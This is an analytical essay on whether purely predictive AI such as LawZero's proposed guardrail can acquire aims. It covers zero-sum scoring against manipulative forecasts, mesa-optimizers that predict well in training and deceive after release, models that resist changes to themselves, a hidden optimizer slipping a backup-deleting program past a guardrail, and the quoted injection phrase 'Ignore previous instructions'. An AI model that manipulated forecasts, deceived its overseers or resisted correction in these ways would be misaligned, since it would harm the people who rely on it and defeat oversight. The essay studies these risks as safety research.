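One solution is to leave the decision partly to chance. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011, according to Hudson, that an expert will report honestly if the decision-maker gives every action some probability and weights the scores to compensate. If the doctors withheld extra care from one patient in 100, they would multiply the score for that patient by 100. Lying about extra care would then no longer help the expert, because the lie would count in full however rarely the doctors gave that care. But the doctors would have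 to withhold care that they believed would save a life. Hudson doubts that people could commit themselves to truly terrible actions at random, and very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of data.

Designers can also give up symmetry and reward the predictor for results. If a surviving patient is worth 1 and a death 0, the predictor receives 0.8 on average when the doctors give extra care and 0.1 when they don't, so it does better when they give extra care. This reward alone doesn't ensure an accurate forecast, since 30% would lead to the same decision as 20%. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a reward for accuracy that is too small to change the preferred decision. Here the two actions differ by 0.7, so a bonus of up to 0.5 for accuracy would be safe. The predictor then has a stake in the outcome that its designers chose.

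### Taking predictability out of the score

Boeken and colleagues also propose a way to remove the stake. Since the trouble comes from the term q(1 − q), they would estimate that term and subtract it, leaving only the penalty for misreporting. This takes at least two outcomes under the same forecast and decision. If n patients received the same care and the same forecast p, and a share s of them died, the estimated penalty is

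(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

For example, if the forecast was 0.2 and three of ten patients died, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.21/9, or about −0.013. A single estimate may be negative, but the average over many such groups is exactly (p − q)². The predictor then gains nothing by steering doctors towards the more predictable treatment. It also loses nothing by lying about a treatment they don't give, so honesty is one of its best options but not the only one.

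In the thousand towns, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.97 would both have an expected penalty of zero, so the score would give the predictor no reason to start bank runs or to avoid them. For the film, only the correct forecast of 0.571 would have a penalty of zero, provided there were several similar films to average over. The method doesn't work for a single election or war, because you can't tell from one outcome how uncertain the event was.

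### Two predictors in competition

Hudson removes the same term with a second predictor. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, so the two scores always add up to zero. With the Brier loss, the first predictor's expected loss is

[(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)².

The uncertainty of the event affects both predictors equally and cancels out. Neither gains from steering people towards a predictable action, and each can improve its score only by being more accurate than the other.

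The decision-maker also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree about an action. In Hudson's main theorem, the rule is to believe the more favourable forecast. Suppose one predictor falsely forecasts that extra care leads to death in 95% of cases, while the other reports its true estimate of 20%. The doctors believe the 20% and give the care. The dishonest predictor's expected loss is 0.5625 greater than its rival's. If both predictors give the false forecast, the doctors withhold the care and both score zero, but either could gain 0.5625 by switching to the truth. The rule also protects against exaggerated praise. A predictor that overstates the benefits of a poor treatment may lead the doctors to choose it, but its forecast will then be tested, and an honest rival will score better.

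Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where neither predictor can do better by changing its own forecasts) the decision-maker takes the action they would have chosen with full knowledge, and both forecasts for that action are correct. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, but not wildly wrong, because the other predictor could exploit a very bad forecast. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee this result. Such honesty is therefore unlikely to arise unless designers build it in.

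Broad descriptions of the actions can bring the old problem back. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecast could still influence what they order there. Hudson proposes describing actions in great detail and repeatedly asking which half of the list contains the best one. For 1,024 possible meals, this takes about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the scheme in a small artificial world with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to take actions with forecasts it liked. Hudson let training account for how forecasts changed the loss by changing the decision, so that the predictors would learn to manipulate the decision if that lowered their loss.

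When Hudson trained predictors without any safeguard, they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions, which made their forecasts for the chosen action the most accurate of all. Their average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When Hudson trained the predictors with zero-sum scores, both measures of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving. This happened whether a predictor competed against an identical copy of itself or a slightly different version, made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

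A second experiment started with a predictor that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared zero-sum training, in which predictors compete, with blocking the path from the loss through the decision, a method that resembles training on historical data. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking. Competition between slightly different versions reduced manipulation faster and further than blocking did, a statistically significant difference. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of predictors and the way the decision-maker combined their forecasts.

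The second experiment is more interesting for the dispute with LawZero because blocking the path reduced manipulation even in a predictor that had already learned to manipulate. But these predictors were tiny networks in a world with eight actions, and they could manipulate only by misstating probabilities. We can't infer much about a system that could plan its answers.

The theorem also assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose two treatments have death rates of 20% and 25%. Both predictors know the rate for the better treatment, but one wrongly believes that the worse treatment kills 60% of patients. Its better-informed rival can claim the worse treatment has a death rate of only 19%. The doctors then choose that treatment, and the rival wins by about 0.12 because its error is much smaller. It would have won nothing if the doctors had chosen the better treatment.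 Hudson considers this less of a concern when both predictors are versions of the same model, and names it as a subject for further work.

### A simpler scheme with two predictors

In a forum discussion of an early version of the proposal, Caspar Oesterheld objected that there is a more obvious way to use two predictors with the same information. The decision-maker asks one for a recommendation and rewards it according to how good the result is. The other predicts what will happen if the decision-maker follows the recommendation, and is scored on accuracy in the ordinary way. Since the second predictor doesn't influence the decision, it has no reason to lie. Both remain honest even if they have different information, which Hudson's theorem doesn't guarantee.

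Hudson replied that this scheme can reward the recommendation only if it has a specification of what the decision-maker wants. If people could write such a specification, they could train an AI to pursue it directly and wouldn't need predictions. With zero-sum scoring, people look at the forecasts and choose for themselves.

Oesterheld answered that nobody has to write anything down in advance, because the decision-maker can rate the result afterwards. He thought judging one actual outcome would be much easier than comparing forecasts that cover an enormous range of possible outcomes. He also worried that predictors would learn to make a forecast look attractive, as chatbots learn to please the people who rate them. He later conceded that Hudson's method has the clear advantage of working for people who don't simply maximize the average value of the outcome, but he didn't consider this very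 important.

Oesterheld is probably right that his scheme is easier to use, but it gives the recommending predictor a stake in the decision-maker's rating. Hudson's paper points out that rewarding results can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or their ability to report it. For example, a predictor rewarded according to doctors' ratings could gain by recommending whatever made the doctors easier to satisfy. Under zero-sum scoring, equally informed predictors would gain nothing from such a change, because it would not make either more accurate than the other.

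## The case that capable predictors acquire aims

Oesterheld and Hudson worry about predictors that go wrong because they are scored on events they can influence. LawZero's developers avoid such scoring by training their predictor on a closed record. Some AI safety researchers think a predictor like this could acquire aims anyway. To predict difficult things well, a system may have to decide what to think about, look several steps ahead and understand its own place in the world. Agents use the same skills to get what they want, so training a system only to be accurate might still give it preferences about outcomes.

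### The Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a general-purpose prediction machine that might start making self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer in the story notices a circularity in asking how likely an observation is given the machine's answer. The answer is the observation the machine expects, so the question amounts to asking how likely an event is given that it happens.

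Two days later, John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain clearly how such a machine might go wrong if it had no sense of self. Maxwell compared present-day learning algorithms to Cartesian dualists, who think of the mind as separate from the physical world. An algorithm given data about itself looks for patterns in it as it would in any other data. The machine might therefore learn that something called the Predict-O-Matic makes good forecasts without connecting that name to its own calculations.

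Maxwell gave the example of a stock analyst who believes a company is overvalued. Before publishing a column that says so, the analyst realizes that it would make investors sell, and the shares would then no longer be overvalued. So the analyst looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell argued that this search for a fixed point is an extra step, which a plain predictor has no reason to take.

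Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments. He argued that if the data reveal so much about the machine that it has to model itself, the network will contain the same information twice, once in the part that makes predictions and once in its description of how the Predict-O-Matic makes them. Training tends to produce simple networks, so he expected it to merge the two, and the machine would then treat the Predict-O-Matic as itself. Maxwell objected that a file-compression program doesn't compress its own source code unusually well just because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger replied that modern predictive models have no separate, hard-coded part that makes predictions, because developers train the whole network.

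Hubinger's argument applies only if the data contain a lot of information about the predictor. LawZero's closed record contains nothing caused by the new network's answers, though it could describe earlier networks of the same kind. Having a self-model is also not the same as having a stake in what happens.

Demski thought it was critical whether the machine explicitly searches for fixed points. If it does, it has what he called "handles" for steering the world, because something must determine which prophecy comes true, even if only chance. If it doesn't, it may still drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts. He imagined a person who often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. As the machine learns from the person's behaviour, its forecasts and that behaviour both become more regular, until they reach a fixed point that neither the machine nor the person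 was looking for.

This drift happens only if the machine keeps learning from people who have read its answers. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that training on events the forecasts affect would select for machines that find fixed points. He agreed that a machine trained on data its forecasts hadn't affected, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way.

Another comment on Maxwell's post described a danger that doesn't depend on such feedback. Suppose the machine believes that the metal box on its owner's desk (the machine itself) always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how well the owner protects them, which depends on the box's answer. The machine expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, since people who distrust digital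 records use more paper. It therefore gives that answer, which turns out to be correct.

The same thing could happen with the bank that has two correct forecasts, 0.2 and 0.97. A predictor that expects to announce the higher one will say 0.97, and the frequency of runs will match that forecast. Its belief about itself has the same effect as a preference. But the argument doesn't explain why a predictor would start with that belief rather than the opposite one. The commenter's remedy was to ask only what will happen if the owner immediately takes a particular action. LawZero's questions about each possible release work similarly, because the predictor no longer has to predict which answer it will give.

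### Picking the most coherent story

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, started out hopeful that purely predictive training might produce a safe, highly capable AI. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), he recalls that his first contribution to the field, two years earlier, rested partly on this idea.

In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), Byrnes described how a predictor could come to choose its answers partly for their effect on what it reads next. In self-supervised learning, developers hide part of a file and train a system to fill the gap. The system has to look ahead, since even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Byrnes imagined asking it to name a promising material for solar cells and then giving it scientific articles about whatever material it named. Suppose articles about pyrite tend to be confusing, while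 those about hematite are clear. If the system chooses the answer that fits into the most coherent overall story, it may choose hematite because the articles that follow will make more sense.

A commenter called interstice pointed out that this would be a mistake in reasoning. If the system believes pyrite is the more likely answer and knows that pyrite leads to baffling articles, it should expect baffling articles rather than become less confident in pyrite. Byrnes agreed, but thought a real system that relied on shortcuts might make the mistake anyway, as people do.

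Whether the problem arises depends on how the system turns its probabilities into an answer. Suppose it gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4, then assigns equal probability to 100 possible articles after pyrite and to two after hematite. Each story involving pyrite has a probability of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, and each involving hematite has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A system that picks the likeliest story will therefore answer hematite. If it instead draws a story at random according to its probability, it will answer pyrite six times in ten. Interstice proposes this random draw as the remedy.

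LawZero's design avoids this error in a similar way. The predictor gives a probability for a particular statement, and Bengio and colleagues have it average over a sample of possible explanations instead of committing to the most coherent one. The solar-cell system must also take into account that its answer determines what it will read next. When a predictor learns from a fixed record, its answers don't affect what it reads. Byrnes accepted that developers could fix the training data in advance, but worried that a sufficiently capable system might infer from general knowledge that people were reacting to its answers.

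### Planning what to think about

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a more general argument. The post uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that pursues its objective by considering a very wide range of actions, including manipulating people or hacking its own hardware. The first example is a system rewarded for predicting what a camera will record. It could get a perfect score by seizing the camera and feeding it a blank signal forever. Training on a fixed dataset removes that opportunity, as long as nobody acts on the system's outputs during training.

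But a capable predictor must still decide which evidence to examine, which calculations to prioritize, and whether to keep thinking or answer. Training improves thousands of these decisions per second based on how much they help accuracy. According to the post, if the system later becomes able to hack the hardware it runs on and gain more resources, it would naturally treat this as one more way to predict better. The author regards this as a default assumption, not a certainty, and acknowledges having no theorem to support it.

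*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) calls a version of this the Attention Director Argument and traces it to a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Michael Cohen, who also co-wrote the LawZero paper, and Marcus Hutter defend imitation learners, which predict what a person would do. They first note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a predictor that estimates what is true instead of imitating people, but their answer to the Attention Director Argument is more general.

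Cohen and Hutter suppose that the predictor contains a part that directs its attention in order to produce an accurate answer. That part needs a model of what its choices affect. In a simple model, its choices affect only the current calculation, which ends when the predictor gives its answer. In a more complex model, they also change the state of a real computer on Earth, and through it the outside world. Both models fit everything the part has experienced, since its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation. Cohen and Hutter expect it to use the simpler model, so it would have no reason to try to take over the world.

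Cohen and Hutter argue that planning requires a more complex model than prediction, even if a predictor of human behaviour already knows a great deal about Earth, including the computer it runs on. A planner has to compare actions it might take, including those it won't, so it needs more than a description of what the computer actually does. It also needs rules for adding hypothetical actions to its model of Earth, and these rules make the model more complex.

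Computers can have effects through unintended channels, such as radio signals from their memory, but engineers design them to behave predictably in normal use. Cohen and Hutter argue that an attention director that has never encountered such an effect is unlikely to search for one.

This reply is convincing when the choices concern only internal calculations. It is weaker if the predictor can use search engines, databases or other programs, because modelling the outside effects of using them may improve its answers. Bengio and colleagues allow the wider system to use such tools to reduce error on the current question. They also say that a learned component that selects the tool calls should be judged by whether it improves the training objective, not by its effects on the world. Such a component would still be an attention director, but unlike the one Cohen and Hutter describe, it would receive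 information about how its choices affect things outside its own calculation.

LawZero's predictor also includes a component called the Explainer, which suggests statements that might help answer a question. For a question about a bank's solvency, these might include "The bank's property loans are overvalued" or "Large depositors have started to leave". The Explainer therefore also directs the predictor's attention. But if it can only propose statements for the same predictor to evaluate, the simpler model describes the situation well.

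### An aim that goes beyond the question

A predictor might acquire the aim of keeping its error low, and that aim could extend beyond the question it is answering. On a closed record, where the outcomes are already fixed, aiming to answer each question accurately and aiming to keep total error low lead to the same forecasts, because no answer can make another question easier. Training on such a record therefore can't distinguish predictors with these two aims. They could behave differently after release, when a forecast may influence events and make later questions easier to answer.

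One reason to expect the broader aim is that it may be easier to describe. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* notes that making good predictions "without doing any weird stuff" is less simple than it sounds. A designer would have to specify which ways of becoming accurate to exclude.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a related argument by David Krueger, which they call the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. When a person tries to accomplish something, "do it as well as possible" may be a simpler description of their behaviour than "do it as a person would". An imitator that learned the simpler description might use means that no person would consider, including seizing control of humanity.

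Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to account for all its training data. Humans often act imperfectly, so the imitator would need a cumbersome theory in which people behave like humans in most situations and like perfect planners in a few. Even very careful people don't take over the world to make sure a project succeeds, and an AI clever enough to do so should notice this difference between people and perfect planners.

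The argument from the data works well for imitation, because human behaviour is evidence against the hypothesis of perfect planning. It doesn't work for a forecaster trained on a closed record, because the record contains no cases in which a forecaster could have reduced its error by influencing events and declined to do so. A forecaster that only predicts and one that would also influence events to reduce its error therefore both fit the record perfectly, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the first description.

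A network might also be accurate without having any aim, like a calibrated thermometer. The case for a broad aim therefore first needs a reason to expect the network to pursue aims, such as the need to plan its own calculations. Which aim would be simplest matters only if there is such a reason.

### What training penalizes

The main reply to all these arguments is that manipulation usually increases the predictor's error at first. Suppose a bank has a 0.2 chance of a run in each of the next ten weeks, whatever a predictor says that week. If the predictor ever announces a chance of 0.9 or more, the regulator closes the bank at the end of the week and there are no further runs to predict. A predictor that always reports 0.2 has an expected Brier loss of 0.16 a week, or 1.6 in total. One that announces 0.9 in the first week has an expected loss of 0.65 that week and zero afterwards. The false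 forecast raises expected loss by 0.49 in the first week but lowers it by 1.44 over the next nine, so a predictor that aims to keep its total error low would give it.

Gradient descent, as developers normally use it for prediction, doesn't reward a false first forecast for making later weeks easier to predict. It compares the first forecast with the first outcome and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

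The commenter interstice made this argument about an example in Byrnes's post. A system that is supposed to complete a sentence about a new European law instead writes that it is trapped in a computer chip and will suffer unless someone feeds it zeros. If someone obeys, the rest of its input will be very easy to predict. But the real sentence goes on to discuss something like corn subsidies, so training makes the plea less likely. Gradient descent weakens whatever led to the error, even if it was sophisticated reasoning.

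A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* put the point in mathematical terms. Let L_m(μ) be the expected loss of predictor μ on the events that occur when people read the forecasts of predictor m. Developers who minimized L_μ(μ) would reward a predictor for making the world easier to predict. Ordinary training, the commenter argued, is better described by

L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min_m L_μ(m).

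This is the predictor's loss minus the lowest loss any predictor could achieve on the same events. As with Boeken and colleagues' scoring method, the bank's two correct forecasts both get zero, so 0.97 no longer has an advantage just because a run is more predictable.

The post's author objected that a predictor could also reduce L* to zero by taking control of its input and filling it with random noise. No predictor could do better than chance on that input, so the regret would be zero. The commenter replied that gradient descent wouldn't lead to this outcome. If a predictor had made its input almost random but left a faint pattern, it could reduce its error immediately by learning the pattern, but training wouldn't reward it for removing the pattern. Training would therefore push it away from total noise.

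The immediate-penalty argument is good evidence that ordinary predictive training won't create a habit of sacrificing accuracy for later gains. But it doesn't rule out preferences that leave accuracy unchanged. If forecasts of 0.2 and 0.97 would both be correct, a predictor can choose 0.97 every time without losing accuracy, and training will neither strengthen nor remove that preference.

This reply shows that such a preference could survive, but not that it would arise. Training doesn't reward the preference, so it would have to come from the random starting weights, a habit learned elsewhere or an aim the predictor had already acquired. LawZero also intends its questions about each possible release to remove the free choice.

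A predictor could also avoid the penalty by answering accurately throughout training and manipulating events only after release, because gradient descent can't penalize errors that haven't happened yet.

### An optimizer inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for this possibility in their 2019 work. As Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), a model that itself performs optimization is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta"). Outer alignment means making the training loss agree with what people want, and inner alignment means making the model's own objective agree with the loss.

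An inner optimizer can predict well without caring about accuracy. Suppose it aims to have as many copies of itself as possible. If it understands that developers will change its weights when it predicts badly and release it when it predicts well, it has a reason to predict well until its release.

Such an optimizer could come from the ability to predict people who plan. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate someone reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability somewhere. Cohen and Hutter call this the Rational Subroutine Argument. They reply that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what the actions do. If the predictor is simulating someone who wants to manufacture computers, the subroutine may work out which emails that person should send and which payments to make. Its output is only a set of values in the computer's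 memory, and the argument gives no reason to think the predictor would send the emails or make the payments.

This reply correctly separates working out a plan from carrying it out. That separation offers less protection if another program automatically executes whatever the predictor writes. The fault would then lie in the system around the predictor, since the subroutine would still have no aim of its own.

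In the comments on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, the post's author argued that training can't easily distinguish an inner optimizer from a harmless predictor, because both predict well. While the optimizer is unsophisticated, it predicts well because it knows no better way to pursue its aim. Once it understands its situation, it predicts well to deceive.

The other commenter replied that many strange systems would pass the same test. One might predict perfectly in training and then crash after release, and another might instead show a picture of a paperclip. Good performance in training is no more evidence for a hidden planner than for either of these. The commenter also pointed out that gradient descent improves networks gradually. Before a network could reliably tell training from release, it would sometimes mistake training for release. It would then try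 to influence the world and lose accuracy, and gradient descent would weaken the machinery responsible.

That penalty could be very small. If the network made the mistake on one training question in 100,000 and lost an extra 0.49 each time, its average loss would rise by only 0.0000049. Training could also reduce the loss by making the network better at recognizing when it is being trained, although the commenter thought it would be easier for the network to learn not to scheme at all. The commenter's view is plausible, but nobody in the exchange offered an experiment to show which change gradient descent would find first.

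Cohen and Hutter make two more detailed objections to what they call the Deceptive Alignment Argument. They note that the 2019 paper claimed only that such deception might occur, and that its examples were agents trained by reinforcement learning, not imitation learners.

Their first objection is that a deceptive inner planner would need several beliefs that nothing in its training requires. It would have to think of itself as a program on a real computer, know that its answers affect how its weights change, and expect later answers to affect the world. Its usefulness to the network ends with each calculation, so it can treat the world it acts in as ending there too. It also doesn't need to identify itself with any part of that world, because it can choose well just by knowing what follows from each choice.

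This shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring those beliefs with it. A capable predictor may still acquire them, since ordinary text describes how developers train and release AI systems. Bengio and colleagues themselves cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Developers have usually trained such systems on more than prediction, so the evidence doesn't show that prediction alone would produce deception. LawZero's predictor would also learn explicitly what its released answers cause. It could know all this without having an inner planner that used the knowledge, but it would be unsafe to rely on the predictor not knowing.

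Cohen and Hutter's second objection is that gradient descent would gradually destroy the planner. To predict well in training, the network must contain a part that makes the predictions, and the planner only has to approve them. A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so the planner's weights would contribute more to accuracy if training put them to another use. And since the planner can only approve or refuse, it has no fine control over how training changes its many weights.

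This objection is strongest if the planner and the predicting part use separate weights. If they share weights, Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to deteriorate from disuse. They compare it to a network trained to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings. If its developers then train it only on pictures, that training will gradually degrade its ability to recognize artists.

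However, a planner that nearly always approves may receive very little pressure to change. Suppose it works through a switch whose output, s, rises from 0 to 1 along the standard logistic curve. The gradient passing back through the switch is proportional to s(1 − s), which is about 2,500 times smaller at s = 0.9999 than at s = 0.5. Training could still reuse the planner's weights, but the gradient through the switch would do little to cause this. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument depends on the network's architecture and isn't conclusive. Their argument is a reason to think a long-lived deceptive planner is less likely, but they don't estimate how much less.

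### LawZero's answer

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out an inner optimizer. If training reached the Bayesian posterior exactly, the network would give the posterior's answers whatever happened inside it. They therefore worry about a network that only approximates the posterior and uses its remaining errors to pursue an aim.

They reply that the cause of those errors doesn't matter to their safety argument. Their theorem classifies a predictor as dangerous based on its effects, so it doesn't require a test for hidden aims. It does assume that dangerous predictors are rare and that training doesn't favour them much. Arguments that accuracy itself encourages planning directly challenge the second assumption.

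The Explainer provides a further safeguard. When the predictor uses it, an answer is based on a chain of explicit statements, and the predictor must give each one a probability. Suppose an inner optimizer has the goal of getting the guardrail to approve a program that will secretly disable a hospital's backups. It could present the program as routine maintenance, but the training objective penalizes it if the probabilities it gives to "The program deletes files", "The files are backups" and "The hospital needs the backups" are inconsistent with each other or with its low estimate of harm. If the optimizer instead reveals its reasons in the explanation, an auditor can read them.

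The safeguard depends on which statements the Explainer includes. If the explanation omits the backups, its statements could be consistent and still leave out the danger. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words, which would not appear in any explanation. Their remaining worry is that the weights could contain an optimizer that gives generally coherent explanations but distorts the answers that matter for safety.

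They expect such distortion to show up as a high loss. It would if a noticeable share of the answers in training were distorted. But if an optimizer distorted 10,000 answers out of a billion and added a loss of 5 to each, the average loss would rise by only 0.00005. If it distorted only answers to questions that never came up in training, the measured loss wouldn't rise at all. The ideal objective penalizes every departure from the posterior, including these, but developers can measure the loss only on the questions they sample.

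## The case that aims enter through the agents being predicted

A predictor can produce text that serves a purpose even if it has no purpose of its own and no inner optimizer. Suppose a network has learned from 1,000 letters that bank directors sent to depositors shortly before their banks failed, and 800 of the letters called the bank sound. Given another such letter up to the words "Our bank is", the network will assign "sound" a probability of about 0.8 as the next word. The directors chose that word to stop depositors from withdrawing their money. The network produces the word because it is likely, but depositors who read it would be just as reassured.

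This network has no stake in what the depositors do. If people in one town came to read "sound" as a warning, it would keep writing "sound" for as long as the directors did. But its reports can still mislead depositors in the other towns, who take the word at face value.

### Learning from text with a purpose

Bengio and colleagues think that training a model to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives too, including self-preservation, because people with those drives wrote the text. The model needs no reward for this beyond its score for predicting the next word.

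A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. According to *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), base models behave erratically because training optimizes them only to produce plausible text. If a user enters the title of a manual on making anthrax at home, a base model is likely to write the manual, perhaps with accurate instructions if its training data contained them. The title implies an author who wants to instruct, and the model produces what that author would write.

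Hubinger and colleagues considered using language models purely as predictors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), and worried about whose writing the models would predict. If someone asks for a research paper from 2040, and the model expects powerful AI systems to write most papers by then, it may write what one of those systems would write, and that system may have hostile aims.

A year later, in *Predicting vs. Acting*, Margaret Li and colleagues found that chatbots trained on human feedback were worse than base models at predicting arbitrary text. Bengio and colleagues cite this work to support their distinction between predicting what agents do and being an agent. But a base model that predicts text well can still write a director's misleading letter.

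### What experiments have found

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its training text describes AI. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened but persisted after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

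This is good evidence that aims described in the text reach the output. It doesn't show that the models had preferences, because a predictor without any would produce the same pattern. If more of the documents describe AI systems that behave well, a story about an AI becomes more likely to continue with good behaviour. The result is encouraging in one way, because developers can change the text much more easily than they can find a preference among billions of weights.

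*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models that could already write were trained further on plain statements about what they were. Some of these descriptions mentioned no preferences or goals. After the training, some of the models rejected changes to themselves and approved copies of themselves more often than the originals did. These tendencies appeared only in the models' answers to scenarios where they had to choose.

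One plausible explanation is that human writing links having an identity with wanting to preserve it, so the description alone brings out the wish. If so, developers could not remove such drives just by deleting every explicitly stated goal. But the further training makes this weak evidence about systems trained only to predict text.

### A story about a superintelligence

Cohen and Hutter discuss an extreme version of the worry, which they call the Character Destiny Argument. They trace it to a hypothetical that Gwern Branwen published in 2022. In this scenario, an imitator of human text infers that its recent outputs belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI. Such stories tend to end with the AI taking control of humanity, so the imitator continues the story by taking control.

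Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator would have no reason to believe this by default, because people on Earth really did write its training data. Someone could deliberately induce the belief by giving the imitator the opening of such a story. Even then, the imitator would write what a human novelist would write, and no novelist knows how to take over the world. The character's plan might work in the story, but it would fail if someone let the character act on the real internet.

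This is a good reply to the claim that an imitator of human authors would cause human extinction, which is the only claim Cohen and Hutter set out to refute. It is a weaker reply to concerns about smaller harms, since a competent novelist can write a blackmail letter that would work on a real person. It also doesn't cover the model that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which predicts an author more capable than any human.

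### Recording who said what

LawZero would change the data to keep the predictor from imitating the people it learns from. The method, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, turns every record into either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the date and where it appeared. Anything that isn't clearly a factual observation becomes a communication act.

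Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record would contain only the fact that the society's website stated this in 2025. A dropped ball would look much the same whether it fell or the ground rose to meet it, so a few simple measurements would not refute the claim. They still expect the predictor to give the claim a negligible probability because it doesn't fit most of the data.

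The method also handles sentences that are neither true nor false. It records "Hello!" as someone saying hello, and "Red is the best color" as someone saying so. It treats a contested moral claim such as "torture is wrong" the same way, recording only who said it. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the predictor will converge on moral truth, if there is such a thing.

They also add a hidden variable for the truth of each claim, because otherwise the predictor would learn only what people say. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its possible explanations, and the predictor must give that statement a probability.

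Suppose again that one bank in ten is insolvent, and that directors call their bank sound 95% of the time when it is sound and 80% of the time when it is insolvent. Out of 1,000 banks, directors will vouch for 855 sound ones and 80 insolvent ones. A bank whose director vouches for it is therefore insolvent with probability 80/935, or about 0.086, which is only slightly below the original 0.1. Suppose an independent auditor also calls 95% of sound banks sound, but only 10% of insolvent ones. If the auditor calls a bank sound, the probability that it is insolvent falls to 10/865, or about 0.012.

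The predictor now estimates a 0.8 probability that the director of an insolvent bank will say it is sound, and a 0.086 probability that a bank is insolvent given that its director says it is sound. A system trained only to continue directors' letters needs to get the first probability right but never has to report the second.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training will favour explanations that use facts, because one fact can account for many statements. A bank's insolvency helps explain the director's letter, the auditor's report, the late accounts and the queue outside. Without that fact, the predictor would need a separate explanation for each. Facts also constrain one another in a way that statements don't. A bank can't be both solvent and insolvent, but one person can say it is solvent while another says it is insolvent.

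Contextualization may also help against commands that people hide in documents. The system would receive "Ignore previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, not as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, though an attacker might corrupt the program that does the rewriting.

Mistakes in rewriting could be serious even without an attacker. The predictor treats every factual observation as certain, so if the program labels a false claim as a factual observation, that claim's posterior probability is 1 and later evidence can't lower it. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking the data for suspicious observations and withholding more answers where errors could be dangerous.

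### What the factual question means

In the bank example, we knew how often the directors of insolvent banks mislead people. The predictor has to work this out from the record while also learning what "the bank is insolvent" refers to. Its hidden variable with that name might track whether a bank can pay its debts, or whether an expert would call the bank insolvent. If nearly all the evidence consists of experts' reports, both readings could fit it equally well.

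This is a form of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in a 2021 report. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave the picture unchanged. The AI might know about the theft and still answer that the diamond is safe, because it had learned to report what a person looking at the picture would believe. Such reports would have been true in every training case that people could check.

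Bengio and colleagues expect a word's many uses to fix its meaning here too. The same word appears in measurements, in people's claims and in the predictor's hidden variables, and giving it one meaning across all three is shorter to encode than giving it several. That meaning also has to stay consistent across paraphrases, translations, contradictions and logical consequences. If "insolvent" meant only "called insolvent by an expert", the predictor would do badly on banks that ran out of money after experts had approved them.

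That works well for banks, because people eventually find out whether depositors got their money back. It is less convincing for an agent's intentions, which nobody can observe directly, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A guardrail may need to determine whether another AI is trying to deceive its users. If human judges have repeatedly missed a certain kind of deception, only indirect evidence, such as what the agent did later, would distinguish "the agent intends to deceive" from "a judge would think the agent intends to deceive".

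Bengio and colleagues present these claims about meaning as assumptions that developers should test. They suggest asking the predictor for both the probability that a claim is true and the probability that someone would assert it, to see whether it distinguishes the two. They also suggest rephrasing and translating questions, and asking factual questions in fields where the data consist almost entirely of people's claims. Such tests could reveal many confusions, but testers can only grade answers they can check.

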